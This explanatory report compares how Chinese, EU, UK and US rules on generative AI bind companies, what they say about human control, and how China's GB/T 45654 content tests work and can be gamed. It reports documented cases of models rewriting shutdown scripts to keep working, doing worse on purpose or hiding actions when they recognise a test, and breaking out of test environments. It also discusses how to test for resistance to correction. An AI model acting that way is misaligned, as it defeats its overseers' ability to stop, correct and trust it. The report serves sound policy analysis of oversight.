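# What national generative AI standards require about model behaviour and control

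## The rules in the four jurisdictions and what makes them binding

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek are the best-known products. The same kinds of model now also work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2023 China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have all written rules or standards that cover such systems, and all four have also declared that people should stay in control of AI. Whether those declarations create duties, with someone able to check compliance and punish any breach, depends on the legal form of the text, the verb in each clause, and who has the power to inspect.

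Alignment is part of the problem of control. It is the degree to which a model's behaviour and tendencies match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. A model can be badly misaligned without producing an offensive sentence. Many of the rules for generative AI deal with other problems, such as illegal content, copyright, privacy and hacking, and only parts of them concern alignment.

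### Kinds of legal instrument

A law is an act of a legislature and binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act is a law. Its formal title is "Regulation", which in EU usage means a law that applies directly in every member state. Elsewhere, "regulation" usually means a rule that an executive body makes under powers a law gives it. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are a regulation in this second sense. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other departments in 2023.

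A standard is a technical document from a recognised standards body, and it is binding only where a law, a regulator or a contract makes it so. China's main standard on generative AI is GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, whereas mandatory ones use "GB". Some of the companies that the standard covers helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The European security standard is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations.

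A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may take on. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a voluntary tool. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. Guidance is looser than a code of practice. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards are guidance for England, despite their name, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, for voluntary use.

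The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, issues memoranda setting the purchasing conditions, or contract terms, that federal agencies must include when they buy AI. The memoranda bind the agencies, but AI companies have to accept the conditions only if they want to sell to them.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
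| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments | July 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Binding; in force since 15 August 2023 |
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation; Standardization Administration of China | 25 April 2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Recommended standard; in effect since 1 November 2025 |
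| EU: AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024, amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose AI models | Binding; applies in stages |
| EU: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's endorsement | 10 July 2025 | Companies that sign | Voluntary; an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| UK: Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | 31 January 2025 | Organisations that develop or run AI systems or control their data | Voluntary |
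| Europe: EN 304 223 | ETSI | 8 December 2025 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | European Standard; no legal force of its own |
| UK: product safety standards for generative AI in education | Department for Education | January 2025, updated 19 January 2026 | Suppliers to schools and colleges in England | Guidance |
| US: AI 600-1 | NIST | July 2024 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Voluntary |
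| US: memoranda M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Office of Management and Budget | April and December 2025 | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Binding on agencies |
| California: SB 53 | State legislature | September 2025 | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Binding; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | State legislature | December 2025 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
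| Illinois: SB 315 | State legislature | July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power. The European Commission also uses a computing threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and heavier duties apply. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

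Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The National Law Review reported that rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or lenders use to assess credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The late arrival of technical standards, which are not binding by themselves, contributed to this delay. In the recitals to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave it as one cause of an unexpectedly heavy burden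 on companies.

Since 2 December 2026, under the same amendment, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. For systems with other purposes, the ban applies if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

### "Shall", "should" and how a recommended standard comes to bind

Standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A company can ignore every "should" and still conform to the standard. ETSI defines these verbs in its drafting rules and forbids "must" except in direct quotations.

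The same sentence can contain both a requirement ("shall") and a recommendation ("should"). For example, GB/T 45654 has a clause on safety annotation, the labelling of examples that developers use to train a model towards safe answers. Under this clause, a provider's annotation rules "shall" direct annotators to the main safety risks and "should" cover all 31 types of risk in the standard's appendix. Rules that covered only 25 types would not meet the recommendation but could still meet the requirement.

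EN 304 223 recommends, with the verb "should", that developers and operators build in capabilities for human oversight. A separate provision uses "shall" and applies where human oversight is a risk control. In that case, they must design, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight. A company that chooses to rely on other controls therefore has only the recommendation to consider.

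A "shall" in a standard has no force outside it unless something ties it to a sanction or a benefit. In China, the internet regulator provides that tie. Providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must go through a safety assessment and file with the regulator. The Standardization Administration of China wrote GB/T 45654 mainly for these services, with the stated purpose of supporting filing, testing and evaluation. It also offers the standard as a reference to oversight departments and outside evaluators. The standard is formally optional, but a company that needs to file has a strong reason to meet it.

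In its English translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that it is unclear whether the Chinese standard's stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. That doubt probably applies less to results that an assessor can test at the time of filing than to continuing duties, such as having a mechanism for repeating the in-house assessment after an important update.

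In the EU, the AI Act itself links standards to legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties for all general-purpose models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds duties for models with systemic risk. Under both articles, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested to help apply EU law. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it has met the obligations the standard covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

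The Code of Practice is therefore optional, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs it. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code as a whole, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta is not on the list but is still bound by the Act. Under Article 56, the Commission could also approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity throughout the Union.

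Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard, it does not appear to have this legal connection. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it with effect from 31 December 2025, and the EVS catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. ETSI cites the AI Act only as an informative reference. National standards bodies had to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own by 30 September 2026, but this requirement places no duty on AI companies.

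The UK government submitted its voluntary code to ETSI. The UK government (2025) had promised to update the code to match what ETSI produced. ETSI (2025) published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and this became the European Standard in December. The text gained standing among engineers and buyers at each step but remained voluntary.

A contract can make EN 304 223 binding. Under the standard, a developer or operator that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. If a buyer writes the standard into a contract, each "shall" becomes a term of that contract, and the buyer can also require the "shoulds". Failure to comply is then a breach of contract, but it is up to the buyer to seek a remedy, and the buyer may prefer a working product to a dispute.

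The education standards similarly depend on buyers. The Department for Education addresses them mainly to suppliers, but suggests that schools and colleges may also find them useful when assessing products. Some of the standards concern matters that only a company further up the supply chain can fix, such as the developer of the underlying model. The department still leaves responsibility for assurance with the supplier that deals with the school, so a small education company may have to vouch for a model it did not build.

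### Three questions about any rule

A rule's legal form alone is a poor guide to how much it achieves, because a clause in a binding law can be vague while one in a voluntary standard is exact. It also helps to ask whether the rule imposes a duty, whether a model or a company can fail to meet it, and whether failure has consequences.

ETSI's general recommendation on human oversight imposes no duty, because it uses "should". Even a requirement that uses "shall" can be hard to fail. Under GB/T 45654, providers that use foreign training data shall "reasonably" combine it with domestic data. The assessment method in the appendix requires a reasonable proportion but gives no number, so a provider could defend almost any mixture. A rule a few lines earlier is more exact. If more than 5 percent of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider shall not collect data from it. Two assessors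 who sampled the same source and agreed on the definitions would mostly reach the same verdict.

The consequences of breaking a rule usually come from outside the document that contains it. A Chinese service may have trouble with a filing, a supplier may lose a sale, and the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU may face an order from the Commission or a fine. A company that departs from EN 304 223 faces no consequences if it has made no contract or public claim about the standard.

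### Outputs, propensities and procedures

A rule can do well on all three questions and still give little assurance about alignment. How much assurance it gives depends largely on whether it measures what a model produces, what the model tends to do, or what the company does.

An output rule limits what a model produces. Under GB/T 45654, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled responses must be free of all 31 listed risks. The figure applies to the model's unprocessed output, so a provider cannot reach it by filtering the answers. A pass is evidence that the model rarely produces the listed content when someone asks questions like those in the test. The list includes incitement, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and grossly inaccurate content, but it does not cover a model deceiving its operator or resisting correction, so a model that conceals its own mistakes when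 acting as an agent could still pass.

A model's propensities are what it tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the EU Code, signatories whose models carry systemic risk must evaluate propensities as well as capabilities, and must set measurable risk tiers in advance. An evaluator might, for example, give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking an instruction, and count how often it does so. Rules of this kind come closest to testing alignment, but they have two weaknesses. Evaluators have to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in a test, and the inference fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one. The Code also lets signatories define their tiers by capabilities, propensities, risk estimates or other measures, so a company might set its tiers without considering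 propensity at all.

A procedure rule governs the company. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for their AI systems. An auditor can confirm that the plans exist and that staff have rehearsed them. The result would be the same whether the model was well aligned or badly misaligned, so the audit provides almost no evidence about the model. The rule is still useful because a rehearsed plan may limit the damage if the tests of outputs and propensities have missed something.

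## What governments say about human control and human augmentation

Governments that promise AI will serve people usually have two aims, human control and human augmentation, and rarely separate them. Control concerns who can direct, correct or stop an AI system, while augmentation concerns whether the people who work with the system keep their skill, judgement and work.

A system can meet one aim, control or augmentation, and fail the other. Suppose a hospital buys a model that writes X-ray reports. Any doctor can stop it at once, so the hospital has control. But if junior doctors spend three years approving its reports and never learn to read an X-ray unaided, the model has replaced their skill. Now suppose a college's AI programming tutor helps students improve by making them attempt each exercise before it explains their mistakes. If the tutor keeps using a saved password after the college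 withdraws its access, the college has lost control of it.

A failure of augmentation can weaken control over time. The junior doctors lose the ability to tell when they should switch the model off, even though they still can.

"Control" also has several meanings. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It describes two senses: a system no longer operates according to set rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it. A faulty chatbot that anyone can turn off is out of control only in the first sense. Politicians often use "control" to mean the state's power over AI companies, which a government can have even when nobody can stop a particular model.

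### China

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI. The committee wrote that people have the right to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction or halt a system at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control. The norms set no penalties. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, repeats the aim of human control and calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict. It is a diplomatic proposal to other countries and imposes no duties on companies.

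The technical detail is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, has published three versions of it under the guidance of the internet regulator. In the first, from 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes an appendix under which humans should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

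TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, describes alignment failures that people in the industry have already reported. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task after a user had told them to stop. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

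All three versions are guidance. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development its first priority, so the framework does not put control above everything else. The framework may still have practical force. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News's (央视新闻) *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US does. They note that TC260 planned standards for labelling AI-generated content to implement the first framework, and that some of these were in effect by October 2025. However, labelling concerns content, and they also note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

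The regulator has begun to write more specific rules for agents. The Straits Times reports that joint guidelines of May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Developers can easily meet this requirement unless the regulator also sets a level they have to reach. Under the same guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

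The strongest Chinese warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might threaten human survival. The essay is commentary and creates no duties. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, some may read it as the journal's view rather than a policy change, and it does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan also acknowledged that countries broadly agree AI should be human-centred but have trouble turning shared ideas into compatible technical specifications and laws.

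Chinese authors treat augmentation mainly as a question of work and learning. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 warned in version 2.0 of the framework that demand for traditional labour would fall and that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity for independent learning, research and creative work. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), Yang Jianlei argued that AI should free people from dull and dangerous tasks without devaluing their labour. This is one contributor's opinion, and it leaves open who would decide which tasks people should be freed from.

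### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the law's purposes, but the Act does not define "human-centric". The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, describe AI as a tool for people that should increase human well-being and that people can appropriately control and oversee. This description covers control fairly clearly but is vaguer about augmentation, because a tool can increase someone's well-being while their skills decline. Satellite navigation, for example, may weaken people's map-reading.

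Article 1 is part of a binding law, but it states the law's purpose, so a company cannot breach its "human-centric" wording alone. Courts can use it to interpret the other articles. The duties are elsewhere in the Act, including in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

The UK's position is more recent. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

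- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail combines alignment, monitoring and the power to intervene, and each would need its own test. A model could do what people want in every trial, and they could still have no way to notice when it stopped doing so. None of the four guardrails mentions skills or employment, though Burnham said that AI could help create good jobs.

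The compact is a negotiating aim and imposes no duties on developers. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The enforceable measures in the same announcement concern cyber security. A bill before Parliament would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would introduce tougher fines for inadequate security.

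Even a binding version of the first guardrail would be hard to certify today. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

### The United States

The US has the most explicit statement on augmentation. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The plan recommends that federal agencies support this with training, retraining funds and research on the labour market. These recommendations are addressed to agencies, so an employer that replaces its staff with AI does not breach the plan. The plan also recommends research into how to interpret and control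 AI systems, but it sets no level of control for developers to achieve.

President Donald Trump's later statements deal mostly with control and are inconsistent. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only control or guardrails AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already has criminal and regulatory power over the companies, as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Control here means state power over industry. Eight days later, at the United Nations, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and said that US documents would call the technology "super intelligence". His order on that term concerns vocabulary and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, binds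 only federal agencies.

By 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump was saying that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting gives little further detail. The announcement suggests that the US government is more open to international limits than it appeared in September, but so far it has created no duties for developers.

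### What a technical rule on control would contain

A rule that put human control into practice would first need to require a working shutdown mechanism. It would have to specify who may order a shutdown, how quickly the system must stop and what counts as stopping. An agent can start other agents, schedule later jobs and hold passwords, so ending its main process may leave much of its activity running. An assessor could order shutdowns at random moments during long tasks and check, say, 60 seconds later that nothing was still active. The model should also be unable to change the mechanism, since a model that can edit its own shutdown script can disable it.

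Even if the switch works, the model might interfere with it, so the rule would need to require tests of whether the model resists correction. An assessor would set a task, interrupt it or change the goal halfway, and count the runs in which the model delayed, misreported its progress or tampered with the controls. The rule would also have to specify whose instructions the model must follow. TC260 lists refusal of a user's instructions among unwanted behaviours, but a well-aligned model should refuse to help a user build a weapon. A model can refuse harmful requests and still obey an authorised order to stop.

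The number of test runs also matters. If a model shows no resistance in *n* independent runs, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of resistance is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 runs with no resistance, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean up to 10,000 incidents in a million uses. This calculation fails for models that recognise tests, like those TC260 describes, so a serious rule would also require evidence on whether the model could tell it was being tested.

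The rule would also have to limit what a system may do without approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, says continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours, while reviewing only the 20 riskiest takes ten minutes. The rule would therefore have to list the actions that need approval, such as deleting data, spending money or obtaining new access rights, and require software outside the model to block them until a person agrees.

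### What a technical rule on augmentation would contain

For augmentation, the corresponding starting point is output that a person can check. Sources and intermediate steps help, but a system can easily meet a requirement to provide an explanation by giving a plausible one that nobody can verify. An assessor could better test human checking by planting errors in 20 of 100 reports and recording how many the usual staff catch in the time they normally have. If they catch three, the hospital's human check provides little protection, however clear the reports look.

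The rule would need measures against over-reliance, where people accept a system's answer even though their own judgement would have been better. A product might ask users for their answer before showing its own, or an employer might schedule regular work without AI. An assessor would test whether such measures succeed by comparing people's unaided performance before they start using the system and several months later. A decline would not always be a problem, since few people need to do long division by hand. The rule would have to identify the skills people must keep, which are probably those they need to supervise the system or take over when it fails.

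A further clause would require an organisation to justify removing a person from a decision or a job before doing so. The organisation would have to show what that person contributes, how the system performs in rare cases as well as common ones, who is responsible for mistakes and who could step in during an outage. Someone would need the power to reject the justification, or it would become a paperwork exercise. The main objection is that delay can also do harm. If a model reads X-rays more accurately than doctors do, patients suffer while the hospital makes its case. That is a reason to require a justification instead of banning replacement, and to count evidence of better results in the organisation's favour.

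These duties would fall largely on employers, schools and hospitals. Before release, a developer can test whether its model resists shutdown, but cannot know which jobs its customers will cut or how closely their staff will read the output.

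## China's tests of what a model says

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to assess the model and satisfy the internet regulator. The standard GB/T 45654 sets out the tests in unusual detail, including question counts and pass marks. Nearly all of them concern the content of training data and answers. The tests roughly follow the order a provider builds a model, starting with the data.

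### Choosing and cleaning the data

The first test applies to each source of data, which can be a website, a commercial supplier or an open-source dataset. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to sample a source before and after collecting from it, and the 5 percent limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content applies both times. If the source fails the second check, the provider may not train on the data it has collected. Such content covers 29 of the 31 types of risk in the standard's first appendix, including incitement to subvert the state, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy, so a website with no political content could still fail if it hosts pirated novels.

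Data from a source that passes still needs filtering. An assessor then manually examines at least 4,000 items of each kind of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of what it covers must be acceptable. A set of a billion documents could pass the manual check even if 4 percent of them, or 40 million, were unacceptable.

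The 5 percent rule is easier to evade than the spot checks. The assessor verifies it by reading at least a tenth of the provider's own sampling records and does not have to sample the sources again. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may use non-compliant data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce.

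### Training for safe answers

During training, the provider must treat the safety of the model's unprocessed output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard gives two example methods. The provider can test the model with risky questions, adjust it and retest it, or fine-tune it (train it further) on examples that annotators have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, but spot checks are enough for labels used to teach the model ordinary tasks. The same clause also covers security checks for backdoors.

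An assessor can confirm that the provider took some safety measures and recorded the results. The clause does not set a minimum for how heavily the provider should weigh safety against usefulness or speed, so a provider could comply with fairly modest effort.

The first method also makes the exam that follows less reliable. A provider may use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retest it, and the standard does not require any questions that the model has never seen. A model could learn acceptable answers to 2,000 questions and do much worse on 2,000 new ones. Providers are supposed to update their banks at least once a month, which reduces the problem if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

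### The question banks and pass marks

The exam uses three banks of questions. The largest, with at least 2,000, tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The other two have at least 500 each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

| Category of risk | Types | Examples | Minimum per type in the main bank | Minimum per type in the "should refuse" bank |
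|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 | None |
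| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful medical content | 20 | None |

For the main test, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions and has people judge the answers, then draws at least 1,000 for an automated check with keywords or classification models (software that sorts text into categories). At least 90 percent of the answers must pass in each check. The test uses the model's unfiltered output, which is one of the better features of the design because a filter in one company's app doesn't protect another company that uses the same model without it.

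A model could do well on the main test by refusing everything, since a refusal contains hardly any of the listed risks. To prevent this, an assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of two other question banks. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way instead of avoiding them.

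The 90 percent mark is a "shall" requirement in the main text. The main text also requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others, but it sets no percentage for either. The 95 and 5 percent marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so a provider could in principle propose another way to measure refusals, though it would have to persuade the regulator.

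### What a passing score can hide

Luck has little effect on the result with a sample of 1,000 answers. Suppose 88 percent of a model's answers are acceptable and each answer is an independent draw. On average, 880 answers in the sample will be acceptable, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. The pass mark is 900, almost two standard deviations higher, so the model passes a single check about 3 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 92 percent passes about 99 percent of the time.

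A provider can improve its chance of passing by repeating its own assessment, because the standard sets no limit on how often it may do so. If a company with the 88 percent model repeated one of the checks 20 times with fresh questions, it would have a better than 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

A larger weakness is that the pass mark applies to the average across all risks. If a risk type has 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, about ten of them appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that fails all ten, for example by disclosing private information every time someone asks, could still score 99 percent. A model that fails every question on nine of these smaller types would usually still pass, with a score of around 91 percent.

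The refusal test has the same gap, even for the political risks that matter most to the regulator. If 20 of the 500 questions concern separatism, about 12 of them will appear in a sample of 300. A model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still reach 95 percent, so a model that never refused a request for separatist propaganda could pass under the written pass mark.

A separate pass mark for each risk would close the gap, but the question bank would have to be several times larger for such marks to be fair. With ten questions per type and a pass mark of eight, a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent on every type would fail at least one of the 14 smaller types by chance nearly two times in three.

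The result also depends on who judges the answers. Providers write their own criteria for recognising each risk. If 16 percent of a model's answers are unacceptable and the software catches only 60 percent of those, the model still scores just over 90 percent on the automated check. The manual check guards against this if the people doing it are independent enough to report a failure. Bit Wise reports that developers run the tests themselves and that almost none use the outside agencies the draft standard allowed.

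### How filing makes the standard matter

The content requirements in GB/T 45654 come from Article 4 of a binding regulation, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article tells providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to subvert the state. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and other people's rights, and take effective steps to make output more accurate. The standard's five categories of risk closely follow the article's five paragraphs and turn its vague legal duties into things that an assessor can count.

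Other articles let the regulator check compliance. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing. Article 19 requires a provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. If the provider later finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter.

In practice, filing works much like licensing. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise spoke in 2024 to several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. A company submitted its self-assessment, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions, and gave officials accounts to test the model before release. If officials disliked the answers, the company fine-tuned the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because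 it could adjust its model and reapply. However, the process could take a long time. The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points and procedures were changing quickly, so details may be different now.

These official tests probably matter more than the provider's own score, because a provider can train its model on its own question bank but cannot easily do so on questions it has not seen. The regulator does not publish its questions or marks, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests find problems that the provider's own test misses.

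Officials also seem to treat the written numbers as a minimum. According to Bit Wise, the technology company NetEase recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial regulators often wanted more than the standard required. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that gives much higher figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the latter concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo later reported in the same newspaper that specialised agencies now help companies to pass the tests.

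By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China added more filed services in the first ten months of 2026 than the 446 it added in all of 2025. These numbers show that companies take part, but not how often filings fail, because the regulator publishes only successful ones.

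### What has changed since February 2024

Most of the tests in GB/T 45654 were already in a technical document that TC260, the committee that drafted the standard, released in February 2024. That document, which the Standardization Administration of China hosts, included the refusal marks among its requirements, but they are now in the reference appendix. The list of 31 risks has also moved from a "normative" appendix, which forms part of the requirements, to one for reference. Annotation rules should still cover all 31 risks, but this is no longer a requirement.

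The 90 percent mark was among the assessment requirements in February 2024. Three months later, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) left it out of the main requirements on model output. The final standard restored it as a mandatory requirement, worded with "shall".

Several rules disappeared between February 2024 and the final text:

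- Companies that built a service on another firm's model had to use one that the firm had filed with the regulator. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama.
- Providers could not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.
- Providers had to test what users typed and guide the model towards "positive" content.
- At least three responsible managers had to sign an in-house assessment, although one person could sign in two roles.

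The deletion most relevant to alignment was a passage on long-term risks. In the February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to exercise caution towards AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. TC260 had dropped this passage by May 2024. The deletion had limited practical effect because the passage set no test, threshold or reporting duty that a provider could fail to meet.

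The instructions for assessors became much longer. For almost every requirement, the 2025 appendix gives a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. TC260 made parts of the assessment less strict as written and easier to carry out consistently.

### How Chinese models behave on political questions

If the rules influence training, models from China should avoid the topics the rules restrict. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions were drawn from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

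When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong, at 8 to 22 percent compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

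Pan and Xu tested whether regulation was the likely cause of the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weak technology is not the main explanation. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. But one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect. All the Chinese models in the study were released before GB/T 45654, so the results cannot show what that standard changed.

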